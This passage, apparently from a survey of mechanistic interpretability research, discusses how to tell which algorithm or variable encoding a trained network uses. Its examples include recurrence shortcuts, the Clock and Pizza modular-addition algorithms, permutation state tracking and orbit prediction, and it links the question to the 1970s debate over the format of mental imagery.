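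Accuracy on valid sequences can identify a network that has learned only the shortcut, because such a network gets the first predictions wrong. Once a network also gets those right, we can't tell from its accuracy on valid sequences which rule it uses for the rest of the sequence.

On random inputs, the formula recovered from one network with a delay of 1 was the original rule at the earliest positions and the two-item shortcut once enough items were available. This network follows different rules at different points in one sequence, so it would be wrong to say that it simply adds the last three items. A network with a delay of 9 also switched, but later, although the accuracy curves had suggested no shortcut phase at that delay. With a delay of 13, the original rule fitted at every position tested.

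The training objective also affects whether a network follows the original rule or the shortcut. Training normally adds up the errors at all positions, so failing only on the first prediction adds little to the total. When Chen and colleagues gave that prediction 40 times the usual weight, a network with a delay of 1 followed the original rule at every position tested, even though the shortcut would still have worked from the next item onwards. However, learning was slower at later positions.

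The diversity of the training data can also affect which rule a network learns. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) studies a task in which a rule based on fixed positions gets every training sequence right but fails when those positions no longer match. It proves that a transformer avoids this rule if the training data are diverse enough.

For four-item rules, Chen and colleagues found that networks succeeded on new sequences only when they learned a two-item shortcut. A shortcut is therefore not always an inferior substitute for a rule the network could have learned.

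### Random beginnings

The first few items of a valid sequence determine all the others, so a network could predict the next item from those and ignore the latest ones. Chen and colleagues tested for this in networks trained on two rules, q(t) = q(t−1) + q(t−2) and q(t) = 2q(t−1) + 3q(t−2). Each sequence followed one rule throughout, and the network had to infer which.

Each test sequence began with six random items, followed by two generated with one of the rules, and the network had to predict the ninth. Five networks were correct 98% to 100% of the time on 200 random beginnings per rule, so they did not need the beginning to follow the rule.

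This result alone does not show that the networks work out which rule applies. Multiplying the polynomials of the two rules, a step that Chen and colleagues use in a proof, gives a single rule that covers both:

q(t) = 3q(t−1) + 2q(t−2) − 5q(t−3) − 3q(t−4).

The combined formula gives 5 after 1, 1, 2, 3, as the first rule requires, and 41 after 1, 1, 5, 13, as the second requires. The last four items in the test obey one of the two rules, so a network using the combined formula would also pass.

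A second test rules out the combined formula. The researchers replaced the fifth item with each of the 127 possible values and kept the next three unchanged. The combined formula depends on the fifth item, so it would be right for only one value in 127. The five networks' accuracy ranged from 91.6% to 99.6%, with four above 95%. They can therefore usually continue the sequence correctly from the last three items, though earlier items still have some influence.

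One of the five networks had a single layer, and it passed the first test at least 99.5% of the time. In two-layer networks, linear probes on the inner units of the second layer identified the rule with about 98% to 99% accuracy. In single-layer networks, including one the same size as the network tested here, the probes did no better than chance. The tested single-layer network's predictions depend on which rule the latest items follow, but it may hold that information in a form that linear probes miss, or it may combine the items without separately computing which rule they follow.

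In another set of experiments, a tag before each item stated which of the two rules to use, and the rule could change at every step. The researchers kept the tags and replaced all the items with random numbers. They hid no items during this test, so the two latest were always available. Four networks trained without hidden items applied the stated rule to the two latest items every time. Of four networks trained with some items hidden, two did the same. The other two always applied the second rule when it was stated, but applied the first in only 29% and 59% of the cases where it was stated.

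These two networks probably used information from further back, as training with hidden items would encourage. For example, if the previous step also followed the first rule, q(t) equals 2q(t−2) + q(t−3), which does not need the latest item. The test shows that the networks departed from the local rule, but not which formula they used instead. With only four runs, one half is a very rough estimate of the proportion.

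### What a recovered formula leaves open

A formula shows which inputs affect the prediction and with what weights. It can distinguish the original rule from a shortcut because they use different inputs. It does not show the order of the steps or what the network stores between them. For example, a network that adds the last three items could first compute either q(t−1) + q(t−2) or q(t−2) + q(t−3). Both routes give the same answer on every input, random or valid.

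For the same reason, sequences that break the rule cannot distinguish w from 1/w or from x₂/x₁. They can show only which pair the network relies on, as in the earlier example with a false y₂.

### Strange inputs and ordinary behaviour

Another difficulty is that training does not determine how a network should answer a sequence that never occurs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) raises this objection to methods that explain a prediction by altering the input, because a network's response to inputs far from its training data is extrapolation. The paper recommends keeping altered inputs close to the data, but that would prevent the test from distinguishing the rival rules, which agree on all valid sequences.

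In *Understanding LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. They then gave the models beginnings that no valid string could have, such as "abaa", and checked whether the completed strings had equal numbers of both letters. After ordinary training, 43.7% did. Two other versions received extra training on such beginnings, one to break the equality and one to preserve it, and scored 0% and 83%. All three versions predicted valid strings about equally well, which shows that these different behaviours are compatible with good prediction. Because the extra training was designed to produce particular behaviours, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce them.

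The type of network also matters. In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) broke one of two rules in each of six artificial languages and tested whether five types of network still followed the other. No type did best on every language. Transformers did well on the more complex languages and poorly on the simplest, where LSTMs did better. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) addresses a similar question in chess, including games with randomised starting positions. These tests show whether a network follows a rule in unfamiliar conditions, but that is separate from the question of which equivalent formula it uses in familiar ones.

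A study of brackets gives the clearest case of a network using one rule on ordinary inputs and another on unusual ones. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of opening and closing brackets. Each training string had either both equal numbers and correct nesting or neither, so checking the counts and checking the nesting gave the same answers. They then tested the networks on strings such as "())(()", which has equal numbers but incorrect nesting.

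Most of the networks formed two groups, one close to counting and the other close to nesting. A small third group accepted only the strange strings that began with an opening bracket. These networks cannot have used that rule on ordinary strings, because it wrongly accepts half of the invalid ones and the networks were at least 99% accurate. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on ordinary strings. Inferring these networks' usual mechanism from the strange strings would therefore have given the wrong answer.

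The same components can also matter to different degrees on ordinary and strange strings. When Li and colleagues forced every attention component to attend equally to all earlier positions, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by only 0.6% on average, while accuracy on strange strings often changed substantially. The two effects were only weakly correlated across networks (0.24). Attention patterns on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a network would follow on strange ones. But networks with one of these patterns followed the nesting rule better after the researchers removed that pattern, so the pattern was a predictor of the rule and not the mechanism that implemented it. This supports the decision to use attention only to choose candidate positions.

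The answer may also depend on when in training the network is tested. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports training runs in which accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed stable while accuracy on inputs where the rules predict different outputs kept rising and falling.

This problem is less of a concern for the recurrence results than for the bracket results. The recovered shortcuts are correct on valid sequences, so they can explain the networks' ordinary accuracy, which the first-bracket rule cannot. There is also evidence of shortcuts in ordinary data. Some networks that Chen and colleagues trained on two three-item rules were about 95% accurate overall but failed on the first prediction, where the shortcut was not yet available. The first-bracket rule appeared only in single-layer networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, whereas the recurrence networks were trained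 with strong weight decay.

A network could still have learned both formulas and use the shortcut only when a sequence appears to break the rule. To check, a tester could use valid sequences and block the routes by which q(t−4) reaches the prediction. A network using 2q(t−1) − q(t−4) should then fail, while one that adds the last three items should be largely unaffected. The tester would have to block indirect routes too, since an earlier layer can copy q(t−4) to a later position.

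## Comparing networks trained separately on the same task

When several formulas fit the training data equally well, the training process determines which one a network learns. Researchers can therefore train many networks on one task and compare them. If every network computed the same intermediate, a finding about one would probably hold for the others, even though other intermediates could produce equally good predictions. In the best-known comparison, small changes in design led networks trained on modular addition to learn different algorithms.

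### Two ways to add on a clock face

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer added numbers this way by placing them on a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this algorithm the Clock in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), and found another, the Pizza, in networks with a slightly different design.

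Both algorithms start by placing each number on a circle. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The Clock adds the angles to get 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the position of 1. The network represents each point by two coordinates, a cosine and a sine, so to add angles it needs formulas such as cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B. These formulas multiply coordinates of one input by coordinates of the other.

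The Pizza instead uses the midpoint of the two inputs, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is in the direction of 15°, and doubling this angle gives 30°, the direction of 1. The midpoint of 6 and 7 is on the opposite side, at 195°, but doubling that gives 390°, which is the same direction as 30°. The network can double an angle without multiplying inputs because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and ordinary layers can easily compute absolute values.

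Each algorithm ends with the two coordinates of a point that lies in the direction of the answer. In the Clock, this point is always on the circle, while in the Pizza it moves towards the centre as the inputs get further apart. The table gives idealised values for three sums that all equal 1. The score shows how strongly the network favours the right answer.

| Sum | Clock stores | Pizza stores | Clock's score | Pizza's score |
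|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.84, 0.48) | 1 | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.61, 0.35) | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.22, 0.13) | 1 | 0.26 |

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. In addition modulo 12, 10 + 4 gives 2 and 11 + 5 gives 4, but both pairs have the same midpoint, the centre of the circle. Using several circles with the numbers in different orders reduces this problem, because a pair far apart on one circle is closer on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this with networks trained on addition modulo 59. A Pizza network restricted to one of its circles answered 32.8% of sums correctly, and with three circles it answered 91.4% correctly. A Clock network with three circles answered all of them correctly.

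Scaling the Pizza's coordinates to length 1 gives the Clock's, unless the length is zero. But the Pizza's coordinates cannot be recovered from the Clock's, which do not show how far apart the inputs were, so the two stored quantities are not recodings of each other. A probe could easily miss this difference, because a linear probe for the Clock's coordinates would have an R² of 8/π², or about 0.81, in an idealised Pizza network.

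Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart mainly with two measurements. The first was how much the score for the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs, as in the table. On a scale from 0 (it depends only on the distance) to 1, the Pizza network got 0.17 and the Clock network 0.85. The second was whether a small change to one input's list of numbers affects the scores in the same way as the same change to the other input's list. The effects should match in the Pizza algorithm because it uses only the midpoint, and the agreement was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. They also compared formulas for the scores, using one circle at a time. The Pizza's formula explained 99% of the variance in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock's formula.

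Because these measurements use inputs and outputs, they show that the two algorithms behave differently, picking the same answers with different confidence. If a network stretched the Pizza's coordinates to length 1 before its last step, the pattern in its scores would disappear, but small changes to either input would still have equal effects. Zhong and colleagues define the Pizza by its pattern of scores, not by a particular circuit, so networks that share the label can differ internally.

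The algorithm a network learned depended on its attention. Attention can multiply one input by another, which the Clock requires. Zhong and colleagues blended normal attention with a fixed version that weights all positions equally. Networks with mostly normal attention learned the Clock, and those with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of normal attention to learn the Clock. Near the boundary between the two outcomes, some networks may be hybrids that use the Clock on some circles and the Pizza on others.

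However, the comparison covers only a minority of the networks. About 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and nobody had worked out their algorithms in detail.

### Are the Clock and the Pizza one algorithm?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both algorithms are versions of a more abstract one. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a whole number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders when divided by 7 and 13. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainders 3 and 10. One can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that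 matches both results.

Because 59 is prime, only an approximate version of this works for it. Suppose a neuron's response to a number follows a wave that repeats three times. Over 60 numbers, it would respond equally to 0, 20 and 40, which all have the same remainder after division by 20. Over 59 numbers, it responds most strongly to 0 and almost as strongly to 20 and 39. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an *approximate coset*. A wave that repeats 17 times gives the group 0, 7 and 52, which shares only 0 with the first. On this account, each neuron narrows the answer down to one group, and combining neurons with different waves leaves a single number.

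The evidence covers many networks with one to four layers and both prime and composite moduli. McCracken and colleagues replaced the first-layer neurons with exact waves without lowering accuracy. They proved that a network can clearly separate the right answer from the others with a number of different waves proportional to the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks grew at about that rate. The later layers of deeper transformers were less simple, because many of their neurons also followed waves in the sum a + b.

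Clock and Pizza networks can still store different coordinates. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programmers' versions of the same search procedure, written with different data structures. A single description of how these networks narrow down the answer can therefore cover all of them, because it leaves out details such as the stored coordinates, which have to be described separately for each type.

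Even the number of waves a network uses depends on its design. Networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding of the inputs use all 29 possible waves for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces the number to a few, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

### Following a series of shuffles

*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) studies networks trained on a task closer to ordinary sequence modelling. The networks received up to 100 rearrangements of three or five objects and had to give the order of the objects after each one. Most were Pythia or GPT-2 language models, some pretrained on text and others starting from random weights.

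Four moves turn the order ABC into ACB: swapping the first two objects, swapping the last two, moving the first to the end, and swapping the first two again. A person would probably track the order after each move, through BAC, BCA and CAB to ACB. Li and colleagues found that the networks fell into two groups, which appeared to use different algorithms, and found no evidence that any network tracked the order step by step.

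In the *associative algorithm*, each layer combines neighbouring stretches of moves. The first layer combines the first two moves into one that puts the first object at the end, and the last two into one that reverses the order. The second layer combines these results and gets ACB. Each layer doubles the length of the stretches, so 100 moves take seven layers. The intermediates are mostly combined moves, not the order of the objects after each move. A probe at the seventh position could still read the order after seven moves, because the network has to predict it there. But the algorithm does not use that order to find the order after eight.

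In the *parity-associative algorithm*, the network's early layers compute the parity of the whole sequence, meaning whether its rearrangements take an even or an odd number of swaps in total. Moving the first of three objects to the end takes two swaps, so the example has five in total, which leaves only the three odd orders, ACB, BAC and CBA. The network then finds the remaining information by combining stretches of the sequence, much as in the associative algorithm.

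Li and colleagues separated the two groups with probes and interventions. For the interventions, they ran a network on a sequence, then ran it again with a different first move. They then restored the first run's hidden states at the first few positions of one layer and checked whether the original answer came back. In an associative network processing eight moves, the effect of the first move must be read from position 1 before the first layer, position 2 after it, and position 4 after the second layer, so the number of positions that must be restored doubles with each layer.

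| Test | Associative | Parity-associative |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for the order | Works for sequences about twice as long with each layer | The same |
| Probe for parity | Works only at the last layer, or never | Works from an early layer |
| Restoring states, when the changed move keeps the parity | Positions needed double with each layer | The same |
| Restoring states, when it changes the parity | Positions needed double with each layer | After the early layers, the answer keeps the wrong parity |
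| Sequences longer than in training | Order and parity fail together | Order fails before parity |

Each network always fell into the same group whether it was classified by probes or by interventions, which is stronger support than either method would give alone. The attention patterns also fit this grouping. Some early attention components in the parity-associative networks attended mostly to the odd moves, and the associative networks had no such components. Li and colleagues nevertheless describe these signs as necessary but not sufficient. An algorithm outside their list could also produce them.

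The parity-associative networks also differed from one another. With three objects, their hidden states encoded parity along one direction and a three-way label in the others. Each label covered one even and one odd order, but the pairs varied between networks. One network might group ABC with BAC, and another might group it with ACB. Without the parity, neither network's label determines the other's, so the labels are different variables rather than recodings of one. Parity and label together determine the order in every network, so the hidden state as a whole encodes the same information. Its second part encodes different variables in different networks, which is unclear if we describe that part only as "the information left after parity".

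Random differences in training, even the order of the training sequences, could determine which algorithm a network learned. Its design and starting weights also mattered, while its size had little effect.

| Starting point | GPT-2 | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | About half of each | Mostly parity-associative |
| Already trained on text | About half of each | Mostly associative |
| Random weights, then practice on parity | Parity-associative | Parity-associative |
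| Random weights, then practice on documents in which certain moves tend to occur together | Associative | Associative |

Pythia models pretrained on text also switched to the parity-associative algorithm after training on parity. Training on documents of random moves did not change the proportion of networks that learned each algorithm, so extra training alone was not the cause. The associative networks generally did better on sequences longer than those in training.

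### Planetary orbits

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, which reported accurate predictions of orbits without a consistent law of force, tests networks without examining their hidden states. For the board game Othello, the researchers took a network that predicted moves well and trained 100 copies of it further, each on a small set of boards randomly labeled 0 or 1. If the network represents a game by its board, each copy should give the same label to two series of moves that lead to the same board, and should often give different labels to series that lead to different boards.

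The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on scales where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer never trained on games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves evidently did not lead the network to use the board when it learned something new. The networks tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves, even though such boards can lead to different games.

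This test deliberately ignores recodings by comparing only which inputs count as equivalent. Earlier probes of Othello networks gave different results depending on whether the researcher described the pieces as black and white or as belonging to the player whose turn it was. For the series y = wx, the test would not distinguish w from 1/w, but it could distinguish either from x₂/x₁.

For orbits, weighted sums of the planets' true positions, velocities and masses replaced the random labels. The network still often gave similar outputs for very different states. The inconsistent force laws came from an automatic search for formulas that fit the network's outputs. Three of the five formulas it found did not involve distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true state, so the search can succeed. But the test measures what a network does after more training,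 so a network could encode the force and still fail if that training did not use it.

Liu and colleagues' probes found force in networks with short contexts and the shape of the ellipse in networks with long ones. They trace part of the original network's failure to how it received positions. Each coordinate was given as one of 7,000 intervals, and the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were neighbours. A linear probe could recover the coordinates from the vectors the network had learned for the intervals with an R² of only 0.86, and this imprecision makes distances hard to calculate. Liu and colleagues gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, which kept small errors from building up when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions.

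These changes made the predictions accurate, but without the short context they did not lead to Newton's method. The shift from force to ellipse was gradual as the context length increased from two to 100 positions. One appendix caption gives the opposite direction, but this looks like a slip, because the main text, the main figure's caption and the appendix's discussion all describe short contexts as favouring force.

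The context length did not determine which quantities a network could compute. The simulations all used the same sun and time step, so two successive positions generally fix the whole orbit, including the measurements of the ellipse. A network given 100 positions could also have calculated the force from the latest one. As with the spring, the comparison therefore shows only which quantities were easiest to read from the networks. Liu and colleagues did not intervene on the networks to check which quantities they used. The networks with long contexts were also more accurate over many steps, so their predictions differed slightly from those of the networks with short contexts.

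The force results also call for caution because a linear probe could recover the force from a network that never computed it separately. Over a short time step, the next position is approximately twice the current position, minus the previous position, plus the force per unit of mass times the square of the time step. If a network predicts the next position accurately and still holds its two inputs, the current and previous positions, a linear probe could combine the three to recover both components of the force. The approximation is poor close to the sun, where the force changes a great deal within one step, and it does not give the overall strength of the force. It could explain part of the high scores, but probably not all.

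Liu and colleagues also probed every layer for the distance r and for r², 1/r, 1/r² and 1/r³. In their simulations, the strength of the force per unit of mass is exactly 1/r², so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. Each of the five quantities can be computed from any other, so linear probes can distinguish them only by the form in which the network encodes r, and only if r varies widely enough. It does in these simulations, where a planet can be from 0.1 to 3.6 units from the sun. If r is spread evenly over that range, a linear function of r explains only 19% of the variance in 1/r².

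Clear differences between the five scores would therefore be evidence about format. They might also suggest the order in which a network computes the force. The force's components are −x/r³ and −y/r³, so a network could compute 1/r³ first and then multiply it by the position. But, as with any probe, a high score for one power would not show that later layers use it.

### How much agreement is worth

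Li and colleagues' GPT-2 models show that the task can be solved without parity. If the team had trained only Pythia models from random weights, most of the models would have learned the parity-associative algorithm, and the team might have concluded that the task requires parity. Networks with the same design, training method and data share any biases these create, so ten networks that agree are not ten independent pieces of evidence about what the task requires. Their agreement does help predict what an eleventh network trained in the same way will do.

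Agreement between networks is more persuasive when their designs differ, as when transformers and recurrent networks both developed a linear arrangement of belief states. But most networks learn by gradually adjusting their weights, and many are trained with a penalty on large weights, so nearly all of them share some biases toward certain solutions. Changing the training objective can be enough to reveal these biases. In one case, making an early prediction count more in the loss turned a network away from a shortcut.

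When separately trained networks differ, we can often draw a firmer conclusion than when they agree. One network that solves the task without computing parity early refutes the claim that every successful network must do so, but finding more networks that do compute it early could never prove that claim.

If swaps between inputs cannot distinguish w from a recoding such as 1/w in one network, repeating them in a hundred networks will not help. Comparing a hundred networks can show whether training regularly produces a format that a linear probe decodes as w. That would describe how networks tend to arrange numbers, and it would still depend on the choice of linear functions as the standard.

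### Comparing algorithms without naming them

All these comparisons required researchers to think of the candidate algorithms first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two networks share an algorithm without specifying what it is. An *interpretation*, in their terms, is a description of an algorithm at a chosen level of detail, and an *implementation* is any network that matches that description under a permitted set of alignment maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

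To make this a matter of degree, they define the distance between two sets of implementations as the largest distance from any network in either set to its nearest neighbour in the other. They also measure how much the implementations of a single interpretation differ, using the largest distance between any two of them. Because of Sutter and colleagues' theorem, the comparison is informative only if the permitted maps are restricted.

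Nobody can list every implementation, so the practical method uses a sample:

1. Make several variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect its answers on the task.
2. Take two variants of network 1 and one of network 2, and check whether the two variants of network 1 have more similar hidden states than one of them has with network 2.
3. Do the same with the networks' roles reversed, and repeat both checks many times.

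Hidden states count as similar if a linear map can convert each set into the other with little error. If the networks share an interpretation, variants of the same network should be more similar only about half the time. The final score, called *congruity*, is 1 in that case and 0 if variants of the same network are always more similar. For example, 100 repetitions give 200 checks, and if variants of the same network are more similar in 190 of them, the score is 0.1.

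Researchers make variants because two networks may contain similar by-products. If a network uses w and only happens to contain x₂/x₁, altering the unused part should degrade the encoding of x₂/x₁ and leave that of w intact. This works only if the researcher has correctly identified the unused parts.

Sun and Toneva first tested the method where they knew the right answer. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two based on counting or finding duplicates, and produced 100 networks for each, with different sizes and weights. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and non-sorting networks. So congruity reflected how closely related the algorithms were, at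 least for networks whose training had forced them to follow a known algorithm.

Sun and Toneva then compared language models that complete sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had concluded that Pythia models of different sizes share one circuit for this task, and that two GPT-2 models share another. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva offered only a possible reason. The result fits the earlier studies, but models from one family also share a design and much of their training, which could make their hidden states similar for reasons unrelated to the algorithm.

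A third experiment compared different tasks within GPT-2. Congruity between naming a word's part of speech and predicting the next word was 0.48 over all words. It was clearly higher for predicting closing brackets and end-of-sentence punctuation, which depend more on grammar than on meaning. Without an independent account of how GPT-2 does either task, we cannot tell whether the higher congruity reflects a shared algorithm or just shared information about grammar.

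Sun and Toneva also prove that the distance between two interpretations and the distance between hidden states limit each other. The limits are loose when implementations of one interpretation vary widely, so even very similar hidden states then reveal little about whether the interpretations match. The limits also contain an error term that grows when a layer's hidden state is not close to a linear function of the network's output. This is a problem for intermediate variables that the output does not determine. In the regression, for example, an answer of 15 can come from w = 3 and x₂ = 5 or from w = 5 and x₂ = 3, so the error term for a layer that holds w can be too large for the theorem to be useful.

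Because the measure is linear, the method treats a network that stores w and one that stores −2w as equivalent, but over a wide range of w it may separate both from a network that stores 1/w, even though 1/w is only a recoding of w. A more flexible measure would treat all three as equivalent, but it might also merge algorithms that really differ. Sun and Toneva say that the level at which the method compares interpretations depends on how the researcher makes the variants. They also say that equivalence alone does not identify the interpretation, so two networks can score 1 even if nobody knows what either computes.

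## What it means to say that a model encodes a variable

Sun and Toneva compare networks without saying what each one computes. Most researchers do name a variable, and they usually write that a network *encodes* it. "Encodes" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

| Claim | Can it be true of w but not of 1/w? | What would count against it |
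|---|---|---|
| *Presence*: the hidden state determines w | No, unless w can be 0 | Two series with different w produce the same hidden state |
| *Readability*: a simple probe can recover w | Yes | Probes of that kind fail on new series, even with plenty of examples |
| *Use*: later layers rely on this information to predict | No | Changing w everywhere the network stores it, and nothing else, leaves the prediction the same |
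| *Form*: the network stores w itself, not a recoding | Yes | Equal changes to the stored number change the prediction by unequal amounts |

Saying that a variable is present in a model's activations is a very weak claim, since it is true even of an untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. Saying that a simple probe can read the variable is a stronger claim, but whether it holds depends on which probes the researcher counts as simple and on the range of the data.

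Whether a probe can read a variable does not establish whether the network uses it. In the digit-extraction networks, probes could read a quotient at one position, but the output did not take the quotient from there. A network can also depend on information stored in a form that linear probes miss.

Claims about use can also be vague. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares research on artificial networks with neuroscience and distinguishes the claim that a component matters from the claim that it does a particular job. In one of its examples, temporarily silencing a brain region involved in zebra finch song disrupts singing at once, but birds that lose the region permanently soon recover. The silencing had disturbed downstream circuits, so its immediate effect was poor evidence of what the region itself does.

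Hu and colleagues therefore advise researchers to state what operation they think a component performs, and to predict which quantities an intervention should change and which it should not. If a network multiplies x₂ by w, raising w from 3 to 4 should raise the prediction by 5 when x₂ = 5 and by 8 when x₂ = 8, and should not affect the network's record of x₂. Intervening on a component that later layers merely need in order to work normally would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But a network that divides x₂ by 1/w would also produce it, so the test supports a claim about how the network uses w, but not about the form in which it stores w.

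### Pictures or propositions

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about the form of what people store when they imagine an object. Some thought it was something like a picture. Others thought it was a set of propositions, abstract statements about the object's parts and their arrangement, in the same format as verbal information. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, concluded that behaviour alone could not settle the question. A stored representation affects behaviour only through the processes that operate on it, so an experiment always tests the two together, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other.

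Anderson proved this for theories with three kinds of process. Encoding turns a stimulus into a representation, transformation changes the representation, and decoding produces a response. Given any one-to-one translation from the first theory's representations to a rival's, the rival can make the same predictions. It encodes the stimulus as the first theory does, then translates the result. For each transformation, it translates back, applies the first theory's transformation, and translates the result into its own representation. To produce a response, it translates back and applies the first theory's decoding.

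The same method works for w and 1/w. Suppose the first pair is (2, 6) and the next x is 5, but a signal indicates that later y values will be in units half the size, which doubles the slope.

| Step | Storing w | Storing 1/w by Anderson's recipe | Storing 1/w by a shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 6/2 = 3 | Find 3, then invert it to get 1/3 | 2/6 = 1/3 |
| Transformation | 3 × 2 = 6 | Invert to 3, double to 6, invert to 1/6 | Halve 1/3 to get 1/6 |
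| Decoding | 6 × 5 = 30 | Invert to 6, then 6 × 5 = 30 | 5 ÷ 1/6 = 30 |

Anderson argues that the rival theory shouldn't be rejected just because the recipe in the middle column looks contrived. The recipe only proves that an imitation exists, and there may be a much simpler one, as the last column shows here. He found the same in an experiment in which people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is normal or a mirror image. In a picture theory, the mind can store the letter as a grid of filled and empty squares and rotate the grid in small steps until the letter is upright. In a propositional theory, the mind can store a list of lines, with their lengths and their angles to an axis. It can then imitate the rotation by changing the angles a little at each step, without rebuilding the grid.

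Both theories then predict the same answers. They also predict the same reaction times, provided that each step in one theory takes as long as its counterpart in the other. Anderson had to assume that the imitating system could work fast enough, and he thought too little was known about the brain to rule this out.

Anderson accepts the objection that a theory that predicted a result in advance deserves more credit than one adjusted to fit it, but he gives the credit to the combination of representation and process. Likewise, a successful prediction from "the network stores w and multiplies" supports the two assumptions together, but is not evidence on its own that the network stores w.

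### Evidence other than behaviour

Anderson still thought that parsimony and efficiency might show whether people use more than one format, though probably not what the formats are. A single propositional format is parsimonious because it needs only one set of laws for pictures and words. But efficiency favours several formats, as in programming languages, which have separate formats for lists, grids and strings of text because each makes certain operations faster.

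He also allowed that physiological data could settle the matter, but he did not expect decisive data soon. For example, the right half of the brain does better on many visual tasks, but it might store pictures or propositions about visual things, or it might only contain the procedures for handling them.

Researchers who study artificial networks are in a better position because they can read and change every stored number. But the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers must still infer which function of the input a number corresponds to.

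### Replies to Anderson

Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, objected that Anderson's theorem does not support the conclusion Anderson drew from it. One of the five fallacies he listed is the belief that a one-to-one function connects the states of rival theories. He also argued that differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

Rounding gives a simple example of how this could happen. Suppose one network stores w to two decimal places and another stores 1/w to two decimal places. For slopes of 30 and 35, the first network stores 30 and 35, while the second stores 0.03 for both. With x₂ = 5, the first network predicts 150 and 175, and the second predicts about 167 for both series. For slopes of 0.001 and 0.002, the first network stores 0 both times, and the second stores 1,000 and 500. After rounding, the stored values no longer correspond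 one-to-one, and we can tell from the errors which number each network stored.

This weakens Anderson's conclusion but does not refute it. A network that stored 1/w with more decimal places where it needed them could make the same errors as the first network. So to infer the form from the errors, we have to assume something about precision, which is again an assumption about the process. Researchers can sometimes check such an assumption directly in a trained network.

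Herbert Simon's *On the Forms of Mental Representation* distinguishes two kinds of equivalence that help clarify the dispute. Two representations are *informationally* equivalent if each can be constructed from the other. They are *computationally* equivalent if one can also extract the same information from each with about the same amount of work.

Simon gives the example of a rectangle twice as long as it is high, with one line dividing it into two squares and another running diagonally from corner to corner. To decide whether the lines cross, one could prove a theorem from a verbal description, solve the equations of the two lines, or look at a drawing. All three representations contain the same information, but most people find the drawing by far the easiest to use.

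On this account, a claim about form is partly a claim about which operations are easy, so the difference between w and 1/w depends on what the network has to do with the slope. The two are computationally equivalent for a single prediction if the network divides as easily as it multiplies, but not if a later layer has to average the slopes from two noisy pairs. Slopes of 2 and 4 average 3. Their reciprocals, 1/2 and 1/4, average 3/8, which is a slope of about 2.67, so a network that stored reciprocals would have to convert them before averaging.

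### Pylyshyn's realism

Zenon Pylyshyn, who had also argued against picture theories, rejected Anderson's conclusion more firmly. Pylyshyn (1988) returns to the dispute in a talk, *Rules and Representations*, and separates what a claim means from how anyone could test it. If it is clear what would make a claim true, the claim has definite content, even if nobody has yet devised an experiment to test it.

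Pylyshyn calls two theories *weakly equivalent* if they describe different mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour. *Strong equivalence* also requires the same internal steps. He argues that psychologists already care about the difference. If one theory predicts reaction times from an equation and another predicts the same times from the number of steps in the process, psychologists would prefer the second, because it explains why some answers take longer.

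According to *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the main way to choose between rival programs with the same behaviour. Researchers get this evidence by comparing how much work different tasks seem to require. It is of little help with an ordinary transformer, which performs the same number of operations on any two inputs of the same length. Researchers can instead look for the layer at which a quantity becomes available, but a network could well compute w and 1/w at the same layer.

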